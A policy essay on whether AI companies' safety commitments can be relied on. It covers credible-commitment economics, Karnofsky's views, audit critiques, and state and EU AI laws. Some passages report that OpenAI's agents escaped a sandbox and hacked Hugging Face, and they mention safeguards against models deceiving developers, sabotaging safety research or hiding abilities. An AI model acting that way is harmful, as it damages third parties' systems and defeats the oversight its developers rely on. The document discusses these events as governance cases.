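The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and gave Parliament much more power. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament, which represented people with money to lend, also gained the right to audit the government's spending. Kings could no longer remove judges at will. The overthrow of two kings within fifty years made the threat of overthrowing another believable. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which removed much of the Crown's motive to default.

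The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders would hardly have offered so much more money, at falling rates, if they had still expected the government to default.

Historians dispute how much of this was due to the constitution. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' arguments that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards, though it argues for the importance of a different set of constitutional reforms. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) argues that giving more people a veto can improve credibility, but that whether it does depends on how partisan interests are arranged in society. A veto does not protect lenders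 if the people who hold it would also gain from default. Similarly, a board with the formal power to stop a release gives outsiders little protection if its members want the release as much as the executives do.

### When a self-interested firm keeps its word

A simple condition combines most of these ideas. Let G be what a firm gains by breaking a promise and p the chance that somebody detects the breach. Let S be the sanction it then suffers, such as a fine or a forfeited deposit, and L the business and goodwill it loses. On average, breaking the promise costs the firm p(S + L), so a firm that cares only about money keeps its promise when

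G ≤ p(S + L)

Klein and Leffler's model is the special case in which detection is certain and there is no sanction, which leaves G ≤ L.

In a hypothetical case, a firm would gain $300 million by releasing a model it had promised to hold back. The fine is $10 million, and the firm would lose $600 million in business and goodwill if people found out.

| | Gain (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Sanction (S) | Lost business and goodwill (L) | Expected cost | Promise |
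|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checking | 300 | 0.2 | 10 | 600 | 122 | Broken |
| Strong checking | 300 | 0.8 | 10 | 600 | 488 | Kept |
| Weak checking, larger fine | 300 | 0.2 | 100 | 600 | 140 | Broken |
| Strong checking, larger gain | 1,000 | 0.8 | 10 | 600 | 488 | Broken |

When checking is weak, making the fine ten times larger adds only 18 to the firm's expected cost, and the fine would have to reach 900 before the firm kept its promise. With the original fine, the firm keeps its promise once the chance of detection reaches about 49%. Better checking has a larger effect because it raises the chance of losing a large amount of business as well as the chance of paying the small fine. But if the gain from breaking the promise rises to 1,000, the firm breaks it even when detection is certain, because it would lose only 610.

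### Rewriting the promise first

These calculations assume that the promise stays fixed, but AI companies can usually revise their own safety frameworks. Suppose the firm that faces strong checking lawfully rewrites its promise to permit the model's release before releasing it. The firm then commits no breach and pays no fine. Some people will notice the change and think less of the firm, which might cost it 50 in goodwill, but it still gains 300 from the release.

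If A is the cost of rewriting, a self-interested firm will choose the cheaper way out, and the condition becomes

G ≤ the smaller of p(S + L) and A

Harsher penalties for breach no longer help. A fine of 1,000 would raise the expected cost of breaking the promise to 1,280, but the firm could still amend the promise for 50. A commitment's reliability therefore depends heavily on its amendment rule, which sets out who may change it, how, and with what notice.

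Forbidding all changes would be a poor solution. Shavell explains in *On the Design of Contracts and Remedies for Breach* that parties can renegotiate a contract instead of spelling out every contingency in advance. But a company can edit its own policy without the agreement from another party that renegotiating a contract requires.

The English settlement offers a better model, because the government could still change the terms of its debts in a crisis if Parliament agreed. An AI company could likewise require the consent of a body whose interests differ from its managers' before it changes a safety commitment. That body must have a reason to refuse, or it will consent as easily as the third party to Schelling's bet.

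A notice period instead reduces what the company gains by changing its promise. Much of the 300 may come from being first to market. If a change takes effect only after six months, competitors may catch up and the gain might shrink to 40, less than the 50 it costs to rewrite the promise. The company could also agree that any change will apply only to models it has not yet started to train. It would then have to decide on the new rule before it knew which models the old one would have stopped.

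### The five conditions

The five conditions for relying on a company's promise follow from this reasoning.

The promise has to be specific, or nobody can tell whether the company has broken it. Schelling observed that visible loopholes weaken a commitment, and that vague limits let both sides avoid a confrontation by agreeing that nobody has crossed them. In 1950 the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give European countries more aid for sound policies and less for unsound ones. But it had not settled the baseline amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted aid. OpenAI's promise to release a model only when risks are "sufficiently minimized" is vague in a similar way.

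A breach must also be visible, or p will be close to zero. It is very hard to observe, for example, whether a country is encouraging exports "as much as possible". Schelling's solution was to base the agreement on something observable, even if it is not quite what the parties care about, as when an employer pays a salesman for his sales instead of his effort. An outsider can easily check whether a company published its test results within 30 days of a release but can hardly check whether it took the tests seriously, so the company might publish on time and test badly.

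The checker's independence matters because a checker who sees a breach must also be willing to report it. Suppose a checker has an 80% chance of seeing a breach but would report only one in four because the company pays its fees. The chance that a breach is reported is then 20%, and the firm in the example goes back to breaking its promise. Judges under the Stuarts faced similar pressure, since they knew the Crown had dismissed Coke and Crew.

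A breach must also be costly compared with the gain. A fixed fine deters less as models become more valuable, while a fine set as a share of revenue is more likely to keep up. Somebody must be willing to impose the penalty, too. Schelling noted that a threat to end all foreign aid may not be believable, because carrying it out would hurt both sides, but a threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse of funds would be. A regulator that can only shut a company down has the same problem. Even when a penalty is imposed, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the damage from a catastrophe could be far greater than that.

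Finally, the promise must be hard to rewrite. If a promise is vague or easy to rewrite, strength in the other conditions can't make up for it. A very large penalty can compensate for a low chance of detection, but no penalty will help if the company can redefine the breach or rewrite the rule.

A promise that meets all five conditions may still be worth little. For example, a company could bind itself tightly never to release a model that fails a test that is far too easy. Outsiders can use the conditions to help judge whether a company will keep its promise, but they have to judge separately whether the promise is any good.

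### What the model leaves out

The condition treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the person who approves a release may get a bonus now and leave before any penalty arrives. That person's own gain and expected loss may matter more to the decision than the company's.

The terms are also hard to estimate. Nobody has a full record of undetected breaches, so estimates of p are little better than guesses. Lost business depends on how customers would react, and the gain depends partly on whether a rival has already released a similar model. In the example, a chance of detection between 30% and 70% gives an expected cost between 183 and 427, so an observer with that much uncertainty could not tell whether the firm would keep its promise. The condition is more useful for comparing arrangements, because an observer can usually tell whether a change would make detection more likely or rewriting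 harder without knowing the exact amounts.

The largest omission is conscience. Klein and Leffler left honesty out deliberately, to isolate the effect of reputation. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, admitted that his own view of human nature was "stark and rather jaundiced". In the theory of communication, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats costless lying as one end of a continuum. A term C for what the leaders would sacrifice to keep their word changes the original condition to

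G ≤ p(S + L) + C

A low chance of detection does not reduce C, because people know they have broken a promise even if nobody else finds out. Conscience therefore matters most where checking is weakest. In the example with a 20% chance of detection, the firm would keep its promise if its leaders were willing to give up $178 million to do so. Outsiders cannot observe that willingness directly, but they can look at what the same people did when keeping an earlier promise was expensive.

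## The case for judging people and their record

Holden Karnofsky thinks outsiders should judge an AI company mainly by what its people have done, and not rely on any single promise or mechanism. He explained why in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview released by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in October 2025. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea for one such mechanism, responsible scaling policies, which grew into the frontier safety frameworks that most leading developers now have. Since January 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, largely on its own responsible scaling policy.

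Karnofsky is also far from neutral, as he told listeners. He is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the company at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate". He said that he had never cared about money but did not expect anyone to believe this. He also said that people should not trust him in general, but should consider what he knows, how his position might distort his views, and whether his arguments make sense.

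### Many decisions instead of one pledge

Wiblin said that many people felt duped by OpenAI, which had made wonderful promises as a nonprofit and only partly kept them, and asked whether Anthropic would go the same way. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to do better than its rivals, but his confidence did not come from "one big pledge". He thought people would be disappointed if they trusted a company because a governance mechanism would keep it honest, or because its safety framework was an ironclad commitment. A company trying both to win a race and to be careful has to keep rebalancing the two as circumstances change, and somebody may later judge any promise it has made to be a bad one. He thought it unwise for companies to make such ironclad promises at all.

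Karnofsky offered two alternatives. One is to judge the company on everything it has done, giving more weight to how its leaders have made decisions than to how they talk. The comparison should be with other companies that are trying to succeed, since no such company will act like a nonprofit. The other alternative is to trust no AI company, which he thinks still leaves people free to do a lot of good work on AI safety. He admitted that he has an advantage in judging Anthropic because he knows its founders extremely well. But when Wiblin suggested that people joining the company could judge it better from the inside, Karnofsky replied that anyone can learn a lot from the news. He would take a recruit through a list of 20 things that Anthropic had done more responsibly than its competitors.

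Every safety policy has gaps, so someone eventually has to decide a case that it covers badly or not at all. The outcome then depends on that person's judgement, and past decisions are evidence about judgement. Accountability mechanisms also depend on the judgement of the people who run them. A long record is harder to fake than a document, because a company can write a pledge in an afternoon but has to accept the drawbacks of each careful decision when it makes it.

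### Why rigid commitments can backfire

Karnofsky made a more detailed case in February 2026, when Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped what many readers had taken to be a pledge to pause. Writing for himself and not for the company, Karnofsky (2026) argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that any rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it anticipated badly.

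He put no numbers on this, but the trade-off is easy to write down. Suppose a commitment does good worth B if it still suits the situation when it falls due, and harm worth H if it does not, and let q be the chance that it still suits. The commitment is worth making only if

qB > (1 − q)H

A binding commitment is worth making only if the company is sure enough of its forecast: more than 50% sure when the possible good and harm are equal, and more than 80% sure when the harm would be four times the good. Karnofsky wrote that binding commitments had turned out harder to get right than he had thought, which amounts to lowering the estimated chance that the forecast is right. Someone who favours strict commitments could answer that the possible good is enormous when a commitment might prevent a catastrophe, so even a doubtful one is worth making. Karnofsky would probably dispute the size of that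 good, since he thinks one company's pause achieves little while its rivals carry on.

Karnofsky's example of a poor forecast concerns the theft of a model's weights. Some companies promised strong protection against theft once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In the interview, he said that theft now looked like a small part of the danger. Stealing the weights, retraining the model and running it would take a lot of resources, and anyone who had them could probably find an easier way to do harm.

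Such a commitment can also divert effort. Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy the weights out. Karnofsky considered these limits a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company had neglected many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

People who find a requirement unreasonable may also work hard to satisfy its letter while ignoring its spirit. Karnofsky calls this goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Burdensome requirements that achieve little can turn people against safety policies in general.

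The most troubling effect he described is on the company's measurements. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop training and releasing models if it declared that one had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. His account still suggests a weakness in the argument for severe penalties. A severe penalty deters a company from breaking its rule, but it also gives the company a reason not to notice that the rule applies. If the company does its own testing, a larger penalty could therefore reduce the chance of detection.

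Karnofsky would keep accountability structures. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required many busy teams to cooperate. He thinks the best goals are ambitious but achievable, and gives the example of a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal record than when chasing the world record. He also noticed a milder discipline after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards. When staff considered changing a safeguard, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

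Karnofsky's preference for vaguer commitments is harder to accept. In the interview he said that they sound worse but keep much of their force, because people still ask whether the company is meeting them. That may be true inside Anthropic, where colleagues know what a vague goal was meant to achieve and can see how much work has gone into it, but outsiders know and see much less. Vague commitments leave room for good judgement but remove the evidence outsiders need to recognise it, so his advice on writing commitments makes his advice on judging companies harder to follow.

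### When checking damages the work

Baier worried that people who check on their friends may destroy the trust between them. A related argument about institutions is that checking can damage the work being checked. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) examined two decades in which Britain had subjected its schools, hospitals and police to ever more targets, audits and league tables. She thought these often obstructed the work the professions existed to do.

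Regulators cannot easily measure good teaching or good medicine, so they choose indicators they can measure, and professionals respond to those. If one exam board sets easier papers, a school has a reason to use it even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital that must shorten its waiting list has a reason to favour the procedures that shorten it fastest, even if its patients need others more. O'Neill said that the rules for preparing criminal cases had become so demanding that the police could prepare fewer of them. Professionals also spent time compiling records to protect themselves against far-fetched complaints. The public then blamed them for chasing targets that the government had imposed on them.

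O'Neill's remedy was what she called intelligent accountability. Institutions would have some room to govern themselves in ways that suit their work. They would report their successes and failures, in a less standardised and less detailed form, to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. She was equally doubtful about publishing everything. She argued that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it, and that too many documents can make this harder.

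O'Neill's view supports Karnofsky's complaint about detailed requirements, but not his advice to rely on an overall impression of the people. She wanted a knowledgeable and independent judge, which is an accountability structure. Karnofsky may hold a similar view, since he welcomed Anthropic's move towards external review.

Michael Power, who taught accounting at the London School of Economics, described an "audit explosion" in Britain in a 1994 newspaper article, *Besieged by number-crunchers*. He wrote that audits often increase the distrust they are meant to reduce, because people who feel distrusted behave in ways that justify it. A teacher who faces more audits may learn to fool them. He imagined four truck loaders who worry so much about one of them slacking that they hire a fifth person to watch. He also thought that auditing's failures rarely discredited it, since after a scandal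 such as the collapse of the bank BCCI, people called for more audits and seldom asked whether auditing worked. Supporters of accountability structures could likewise treat every broken promise as proof that companies need another committee.

Even so, Power did not want to abolish audits. He wrote that businesses and public services tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight, but that Britain had gone too far with one narrow kind of oversight.

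The evidence for these arguments is thinner than their influence suggests. O'Neill pointed out that people reported more mistrust in the same years that accountability increased. But in the same lectures she argued that polls are a poor guide to trust, because many people who say they distrust doctors still want their operations. Scandals could also have caused both the mistrust and the new controls. Power expanded his case into a book, *The Audit Society*. In *The Audit Society — Second Thoughts*, Power (2000) accepted that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the audit explosion extended beyond Britain.

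Differing aims also weaken the comparison between hospitals and AI companies. Nurses mostly want what their patients want, so a target that pulls them away from their own aims usually does harm. An AI company wants some things that outsiders want but also some that they don't, such as getting to market first, so a rule that changes its priorities may do what outsiders hoped.

### The hidden costs of control

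Economists have tested a simpler version of the claim in the laboratory. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum or leave the choice free. Agents said in advance what they would give in each case, so the experimenters could compare the same person's response to trust and to control.

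In different versions of the game, the minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points:

| Minimum the principal could require | Average given if left free | Average given if controlled | Principal's average income if agent left free | Principal's average income if agent controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

Requiring at least 5 points cut the average gift by about half. Many agents who would have given generously gave little more than the minimum once the principal imposed it, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. The highest minimum hardly lowered the average gift, because it forced the selfish agents to give enough to make up for what the offended ones withheld. Weak control was therefore worse for the principal than either strong control or none. The effect also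 seems to depend on who imposes the rule. When the experimenters set a minimum of 10, agents gave considerably more than when a principal chose to set it.

Later experiments have had less striking results. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the two weaker versions, with 476 participants. They mostly found hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from different countries as mixed. They suggest that a country's institutions may affect how its people react to control, though systematic evidence was missing.

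These results may not carry over to companies. Agents in the game have only goodwill as a reason to give anything, so a principal who insults them can lose everything above the minimum. A company has other reasons to behave well, such as its customers and the law, and these remain when an auditor arrives. It also has no feelings to hurt, although its employees do. If careful researchers have to fill in forms designed to catch them cheating, some may well stop volunteering tests that nobody required. The danger is probably greatest where safety depends on such unrewarded effort.

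The experiment also measures averages, while people who worry about catastrophic risk care most about the worst case. A minimum of 10 reduced the average gift from 23.0 to 17.5, but it raised the smallest possible gift from 0 to 10. If one careless release could do more damage than a dozen careful ones could prevent, outsiders might reasonably accept a lower average in exchange for a higher minimum.

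### How much a record can tell outsiders

Karnofsky's method depends on past decisions predicting future ones, and Williamson's work on contracts gives reason to doubt that they do when the stakes rise. Suppose, for example, that an outsider thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. Principled leaders always keep their promises. Opportunists keep a promise 95% of the time when they would gain little by breaking it, but only 20% of the time when they would gain a lot.

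The leaders then keep 20 easy promises in a row. Opportunists would do this about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the outsider should raise the chance that the leaders are principled from 50% to about 74%. Keeping a single hard promise instead would have raised it to 83%. This fits Karnofsky's advice to watch how leaders decide, but it also means that a long list of responsible acts may be weaker evidence than it looks. The outsider should first ask what the company gave up for each act.

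Outsiders also see a selected record. A company that did 20 responsible things and 20 irresponsible ones in the same period could publish a list of only the responsible ones. O'Neill, in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gave a reason why this problem is hard to avoid. Untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a deception that others can readily detect will fail. She added that examples of good or bad conduct cannot show, even in principle, whether somebody is trustworthy in general. But people usually need to judge only whether a particular claim or commitment is reliable, and she thought that good systems of accountability can supply indirect evidence of this. On her account, an audit helps outsiders to judge people, so judging people and relying on accountability structures are less opposed than they first appear.

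Judging a company by its people also requires deciding which people to listen to. A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. The same critic had found Karnofsky's own statements about it clear and consistent over time. Two outsiders who asked different employees could have formed opposite impressions of what Anthropic had committed to.

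Wiblin raised a version of these worries with Karnofsky, saying that outsiders often lack the information to tell whether a company's decisions were reasonable, and so remain on guard. Karnofsky agreed that this was hard and called it "just the way of the world". He tries to work out what each person knows and what might distort their views, and looks at how they have performed on subjects he understands well enough to judge. A computer security specialist could do the same by checking a company's security claims and, if they hold up, giving some weight to what it says about biology, but most people don't understand any such subject well enough to do this.

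His other option, to trust no AI company, suits somebody choosing a career. It is less useful to people who would be harmed by a dangerous release whether or not they trusted the developer. O'Neill observed that nobody can opt out of public goods and public harms. A legislator deciding whether to leave testing to the companies also has to either rely on them or do something else, and general distrust doesn't help the legislator decide what else to do.

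### Evidence that would favour each side

Good tests would use cases in which a company's leaders and its structures would be expected to lead to different behavior. These cases are uncommon because careful leaders tend to set up strong structures, and when such a company behaves well, nobody can tell which was responsible. The most informative cases would be well-regarded leaders under few constraints and leaders with doubtful reputations who inherited strict ones. If the well-regarded leaders kept expensive promises that they could easily have dropped, that would support Karnofsky's view. The argument for structures would be stronger if companies with strong constraints kept such promises after a change of leadership.

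Another test would be to have one group of forecasters study only the past decisions of each company's leaders, and a second group study only the company's rules, penalties and outside checks. Both groups could then predict which companies will keep their next costly commitment. There are still few such commitments, so it might take years for either group to build a convincing lead.

The claim that checking does damage needs evidence from companies as well as from laboratories. Researchers could record how much time safety staff spend on testing and on paperwork, and how many serious problems the staff find, before and after a new reporting requirement. More paperwork and fewer problems found would support O'Neill's fear. If the staff found more problems, the requirement might be worth the burden, even if they resented it.

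Anthropic has in effect begun testing Karnofsky's ideas by replacing some of its stricter requirements with a public list of safety goals that it can revise. Karnofsky expects specific, achievable goals to get more done, but wrote that he cannot be confident of this. In the policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. Meeting goals that independent experts considered demanding would be evidence for Karnofsky's view, while repeatedly lowering them as they became expensive would be evidence against it.

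## The case that only outside law can bind a company

Anthropic wrote its public list of safety goals, largely judges its own progress towards them, and can revise them. People who favour outside law think no company can bind itself while it holds all three powers. Thomas Hobbes argued similarly in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler who can repeal a law whenever he likes is not really subject to it, because someone "bound to himself only, is not bound". A company can likewise read an inconvenient safety rule narrowly or, if that is not enough, rewrite it. On this view, outsiders can rely on the rule only if others can interpret it against the company's wishes and the company cannot change it without their consent. In practice, that usually means a court or a state.

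Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, thinks a decade of crises in the technology industry has shown that self-regulation does not work. She also warned that OpenAI words its calls for regulation so that they exclude the products it already sells. Schneier calls corporations "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with". He wants laws that restrict the people and companies who control AI, with penalties large enough to change their behaviour. One of his models is the fiduciary duty of doctors and lawyers, who must by law act in their clients' interests because they need extraordinary access to their clients' affairs.

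Hobbes's argument proves less than some supporters of regulation want, because companies bind themselves every day by contracts, which they cannot change alone and which courts can interpret. The argument shows only that a company cannot bind itself with promises that it alone can interpret and amend, such as the early safety frameworks.

### Turning a framework into a duty

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more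 than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the company's internal use of its models, but the company decides what the thresholds and safeguards are.

The law therefore takes away only some of the company's power over its own rules. A court can now interpret the framework, because the state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow it. But the company may still change the framework without anyone's consent. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, a company could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change a month later. Requiring notice before the change would protect outsiders much better.

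New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's approach, while the European Union's AI Act takes a different one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
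| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries, where these help to limit the risk; the regulator gets the full documents |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code; other companies must show that they meet the Act's duties in another way |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
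| Protection for staff who report | Ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | The state's general whistleblower law | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |

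New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in its shorter deadline for incident reports, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The state has also given its financial regulator broad power to make further rules, so the regulator can add detail without a new statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must register by 1 January. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the fines and reports that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. In November New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

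The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must test the models, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whatever they have promised. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one detailed way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory still drafts its own safety framework, but the Code prescribes much of what goes into it. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. California's SB 53 provides only for a fine if a company breaks its framework.

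SB 53 also protects staff, who see far more of the evidence than outside checkers do. An employee who works on critical safety risks may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. If the report contributes to the company's decision to punish that employee, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. The protection does not cover reports to journalists.

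Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to analysts for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protection for contractors. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that, to address opponents' concerns, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Of the five conditions for relying on a promise, the law probably does most for visibility and least for independent checking.

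### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

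OpenAI's framework set special safeguards for that level, to protect against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, if this was true, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

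OpenAI argued that its critics had misread the framework. In the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, because readers could think that every High cybersecurity model used inside the company needed the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had not found this ability when testing GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

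The system card also contains evidence that weakens this defence. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. US government testers reported that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours. This does not prove autonomy, since government experts took part in the testing, but it makes it harder to be confident that the model lacked it. OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring checked the model's actions only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the safeguards report that its framework describes. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI had nearly admitted the breach.

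The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Two other commentators agreed with him, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher is part of the Midas Project, so this is one side's account. But whichever side was right, her point remains that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

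Only California's attorney general can sue under these parts of SB 53, so the Midas Project could not ask a judge to decide what the framework meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later it had apparently brought no case over the model.

A ruling would matter well beyond this model. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write clearly, because vague wording could be held against them. That reason would disappear, and companies would benefit from staying vague, if courts accepted the drafter's later account of what the wording meant.

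The Midas Project's next complaint depended less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said that it was confident it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires companies to publish summaries of these assessments.

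Companies can also respond to such a law by promising less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new document to comply with it, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. By her account, the new document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for what companies must promise gives even a careful company a reason to limit its legally binding promises.

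### Liability for misleading statements

Older laws against deception apply to a company's claims about safety even if no AI statute does. California turned to them after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the hack. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

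California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. A subpoena lets the state demand answers that a company would not give a journalist or a customer, but it does not guarantee that the answers will be good. The state later complained that OpenAI had sent little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

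On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its promises about safety were deceptive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his case rests on laws against public nuisances and against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The article mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits they produced, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports on what happened. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

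Penalties under consumer law can be much larger than SB 53's because they can grow with the number of people deceived. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion, though courts have discretion over the count and the amount. Deception cases can also turn a loose promise into a binding order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after US regulators accused it of misleading users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order.

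U.S. securities law similarly protects investors by forbidding materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. Because the charges concerned Boeing's statements, a company that built the same aircraft but said nothing about its safety would have been harder to charge.

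Laws against deception protect outsiders less from broken promises than from false factual claims. A company that promised to hold back dangerous models, meant it, and later changed its mind may have deceived nobody. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the company had misdescribed its current practice. OpenAI's present-tense "we do not deploy" might therefore expose it to more legal risk than a stated intention would. Courts also tend to excuse vague optimism as sales talk, and US securities law shields many forecasts that come with adequate warnings. Lawyers who know this will advise companies to reduce their legal risk by replacing "will" with "may", which makes their statements less useful to everyone else.

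### Evidence from other industries

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Its trade association required members to join a programme called Responsible Care and pledge to follow its codes on pollution and safety, but set no explicit penalties for ignoring them. For a 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They found no sign that members were cleaning up faster than other firms, and some evidence that they were doing so more slowly.

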